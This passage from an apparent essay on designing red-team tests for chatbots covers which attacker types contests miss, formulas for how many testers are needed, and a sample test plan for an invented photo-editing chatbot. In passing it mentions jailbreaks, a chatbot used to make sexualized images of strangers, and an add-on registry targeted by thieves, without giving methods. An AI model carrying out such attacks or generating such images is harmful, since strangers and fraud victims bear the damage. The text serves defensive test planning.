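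Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of this in *STAR*. They used software to group conversations by subject. The conversations came from DEF CON, from an earlier Anthropic exercise, from their own tests at Google, and from real use in which people had flagged a chatbot's behavior as undesirable. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Subject | Anthropic testers | DEF CON testers | STAR testers | Real flagged conversations |
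|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Online passwords and security | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Bias about gender or race | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |

Testers in each exercise mostly found what they had been asked to look for, and they spent little time on the ordinary advice that dominated users' complaints. The last column records only what users complained about, and a fraudster who gets useful help from a chatbot has no reason to complain. The 0.4 percent is therefore very weak evidence of how common malicious requests are.

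### Who is missing

These contests largely leave out crowds. HackAPrompt limited teams to four people, and anyone competing for a prize has a reason to keep a good method secret. Tay's attackers instead posted their method for everyone to copy within minutes. A contest can reveal a flaw like Tay's, but not how fast the attack will spread.

Spiteful users stay out of bounty programs because they want the company to suffer, and reporting a flaw helps it. Fraudsters have a financial reason to stay out, since a working fraud may earn money for months, while a bounty pays only once and reporting the flaw usually ends the fraud. They may also have to give their real names to claim the bounty. A prize as large as OpenAI's could persuade some of them to report what they found, but only if the flaw is serious enough to qualify.

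Bored ordinary users are missing from red-teaming contests because signing up takes effort. Many of the people who used Grok to undress strangers in photos probably had no plan to do so until they saw someone else's result. They would not have answered an advertisement for red-teamers, and if they had, they might have behaved well.

### Whether testers' backgrounds matter

Weidinger and colleagues recruited 225 testers, spread roughly evenly across genders and ethnicities, who produced 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. When a test concerned hate speech or stereotypes about a group, members of that group usually judged the result. Outsiders also judged some of the conversations for comparison. The researchers report that matching judges to the targeted group made the judgments more sensitive to harm.

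This is good evidence that background affects what people recognize as harmful. The evidence that it also affects which attacks they think of is weaker. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, whom many Koreans look down on. The participants drew on discrimination they had experienced to work out how to expose a model's prejudice. But all 20 belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study can't show what outsiders would have missed. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

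Testing can distress people recruited because they are likely victims. Kim and colleagues found that the work caused participants stress and negative thoughts about their own group, although it also gave them a sense of agency. The researchers had warned applicants about offensive material and turned away seven who showed signs of trauma. Paying these testers for their time suits them better than offering a prize. Kim and colleagues paid participants $38 for a session of two hours or more, whatever they found, and Weidinger and colleagues also paid for time, so that nobody had a reason to rush.

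Someone whose classmates have shared fake nude pictures of her can explain what makes an image harmful and why reporting it failed, but she may not know how the classmates chose a tool. A good red team for that problem would include both victims and people who know how attackers work. None of these studies compared testers with different motives, which is the comparison developers most need.

### How many testers are enough

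Suppose that a share p of the population belongs to some type of attacker. The chance that one random tester does not belong to it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n testers do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So the chance of including at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each tester a company recruits has an independent probability p of being a given type of person. To have at least a 95 percent chance of including that type, the company needs enough testers, n, that (1 − p)^n is no more than 0.05. For rare types, n is about 3 divided by p.

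| Share of the type among testers | Testers needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 30% | 9 |

Recruiting testers from groups where likely attackers are common is much more effective than recruiting more testers at random. If 30 percent of the people in a forum or profession are of the right type, nine testers from it have about the same chance of including at least one as 299 testers from a population where the type makes up 1 percent. Microsoft's "diverse user groups" for Tay could have been large by the standards of a company study and still had a poor chance of including one determined troll. Even a random sample of the public as large as the group of 2,244 people at DEF CON would have an 11 percent chance of missing a type that makes up one person in a thousand.

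The formula counts every tester of the right type, but a troll who behaves politely during the test is no use. If d is the chance that a tester of the right type does what they would do in real life, we should replace p with p × d. When d is 0.2, a type that makes up 1 percent of people requires about 1,500 random testers, or 49 testers from a group in which 30 percent are that type. If the test removes the motive completely, d is zero and no number of testers is enough. A company should therefore spend some of its budget on making the test resemble real life, for example by giving testers an audience, before it spends more on recruiting.

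Attacks by crowds need several such people at once. If they make up 1 percent of the population, a company needs about 900 random testers to have a 95 percent chance of including at least five. If it recruits testers so that 30 percent are such people, it needs 28. The testers also have to be able to see one another's results, since otherwise the company is testing separate individuals rather than a crowd.

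### A plan for an invented launch

Suppose a company is about to release a free chatbot that edits photos and posts the results on a public page. The company expects a million users in the first month. It can use the formula from the first section to estimate how many attempts each type of attacker will make.

Some of the numbers can be based on earlier cases. The figures for people who sexualize photos are close to those in Fontana and colleagues' study of Grok. The company might guess that 5 percent of users will try to get around a refusal in a given month, since a quarter of British chatbot users said they had tried at some point. The other shares and the harm scores are guesses. A harm score of 1 means a rude picture that bothers only the person who asked for it, and each score accounts for failed attempts.

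| Attacker | Share of users | Attempts each | Total attempts | Harm per attempt | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users | 5% | 3 | 150,000 | 1 | 150,000 |
| People who sexualize photos of others | 4% | 2 | 80,000 | 20 | 1,600,000 |
| Pranksters from a message board | 0.1% | 20 | 20,000 | 5 | 100,000 |
| Dedicated jailbreakers | 0.01% | 200 | 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| Resellers opening fake accounts | 0.001% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 |
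| Fraudsters making false documents | 0.01% | 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 250,000 |

In this example, curious users make more than half of the attempts but cause only 6 percent of the harm, while fraudsters make the fewest attempts and cause the second-most harm. A company that planned its tests around frequency would spend most of its time on users who cause little harm. One that considered only the worst possible outcome might put fraud ahead of sexualized photos, which cause over six times as much harm.

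The company should use the harm scores to decide what to test first and which failures should delay the launch. The number of testers for each problem should depend on how hard the attack is to find and how rare suitable testers are, not on the harm score. Sexualized photos, for example, account for 68 percent of the harm, but if the chatbot makes them on request, the first tester will discover this within a minute.

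| Attacker | Testers | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| People who sexualize photos of others | 9 | Content moderators and people who have helped victims, using photos of adults who have agreed to it |
| Fraudsters | 9 | Fraud investigators from banks and insurers |
| Dedicated jailbreakers | 9 | People with good results in past contests |
| Curious users | 59 | Ordinary people, paid by the hour, who use the chatbot at home with no set target |
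| Pranksters | 28 | Regulars on forums that enjoy pranks, in a shared chat where they can vote on the results |
| Resellers | 4 | Staff who have investigated fake accounts |

The group size of nine is based on the assumption that about 30 percent of the people recruited can think of what the real attacker would do. That figure is optimistic for bank investigators, who mainly know the frauds that banks have caught. Recruiting 59 ordinary users gives a 95 percent chance of including someone from a type that makes up 5 percent of users, but this helps only if the recruits behave as they would in private. The plan leaves out people who might hire a botnet to overload the service, because they need not be users. Engineers can test for that by simulating heavy traffic.

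The forecast's ranking is sensitive to its guesses. If only 0.4 percent of users would sexualize photos of others, that row's total falls to 160,000 and the row drops from first to third. The company should see how the ranking changes when it makes each guess ten times larger or smaller. It should also record real attempts by type after the launch, so that its next plan depends less on guesses.

### Objections and alternatives

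The plan above uses types to choose volunteers and design tests, never to decide how to treat a user. Recruiting by type may still look like profiling, and a company could misuse the forecast to treat some of its customers as suspects. The British survey suggests this would work badly, because women made up about a quarter of those who had tried to get around a refusal, and only about a third of the respondents who were not women had tried. A company that watched only men would therefore miss many of the people it was looking for, and most of those it watched would not have tried. Experience, such as having moderated a forum, is a more informative basis for recruiting testers than age or sex.

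A wrong forecast is a more serious problem. Project MARC's raters gave very different scores to the same camera, and a team predicting who will attack a new kind of product may do no better. A detailed plan can be worse than none if it convinces managers that they have covered everything. The company can protect itself by giving some testers no forecast and no target, and by treating any finding that fits no row of the table as a sign that rows are missing. It will still miss some attackers, but a company that makes no forecast in effect assumes that the people who happen to join its user study represent the public.

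Automated red teams might make much of this recruitment unnecessary. An AI system can make thousands of attempts cheaply and does not suffer from reading abuse. Before its public challenge, Anthropic tested its safeguard on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts and found that the safeguard cut their success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The test was useful for comparing two versions of the system, but it did not show whether a determined person could find a universal jailbreak. In the public challenge, one team found one within a week.

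AI systems have become far more capable since early 2025, so this example probably understates what an automated team can now find. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's own models to attack its defenses. Even here, people help choose what to attack. A model can imitate a prankster or a fraudster, but only if someone thinks to ask it. Automation is likely to take over much of the work of attempting attacks, especially if skilled volunteers are becoming scarce. People will still be needed to suggest what others might want from the system and to judge how much a result would hurt them.

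The strongest alternative is to release the system to a few people, watch what they do, and then let in more. Real users act on their own motives, which removes the main weakness of a test. Sample size is also less of a problem, since 10,000 early users would almost certainly include some of the invented company's pranksters, although they would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a reseller. A company can also fix faults as they appear. Anthropic notes that it could do this with real traffic, but it left its safeguard unchanged throughout the public challenge.

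But a small release also attracts little attention, and some attackers may not appear until a system is well known. The known thieves arrived at OpenClaw's add-on registry only when the agent became famous, after two months of obscurity. Anyone who watched the registry only during those two months would have concluded that it was safe. Pranksters who get early access may likewise wait until they have an audience.

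Staged release also exposes people who never agreed to take part. If an early user of the hypothetical chatbot makes a fake nude from a stranger's photograph, the company learns of the flaw only after the stranger has been harmed. The company can leave early users to find minor faults, such as rude answers that only the user sees, but it should test for attacks on other people before any users get access.
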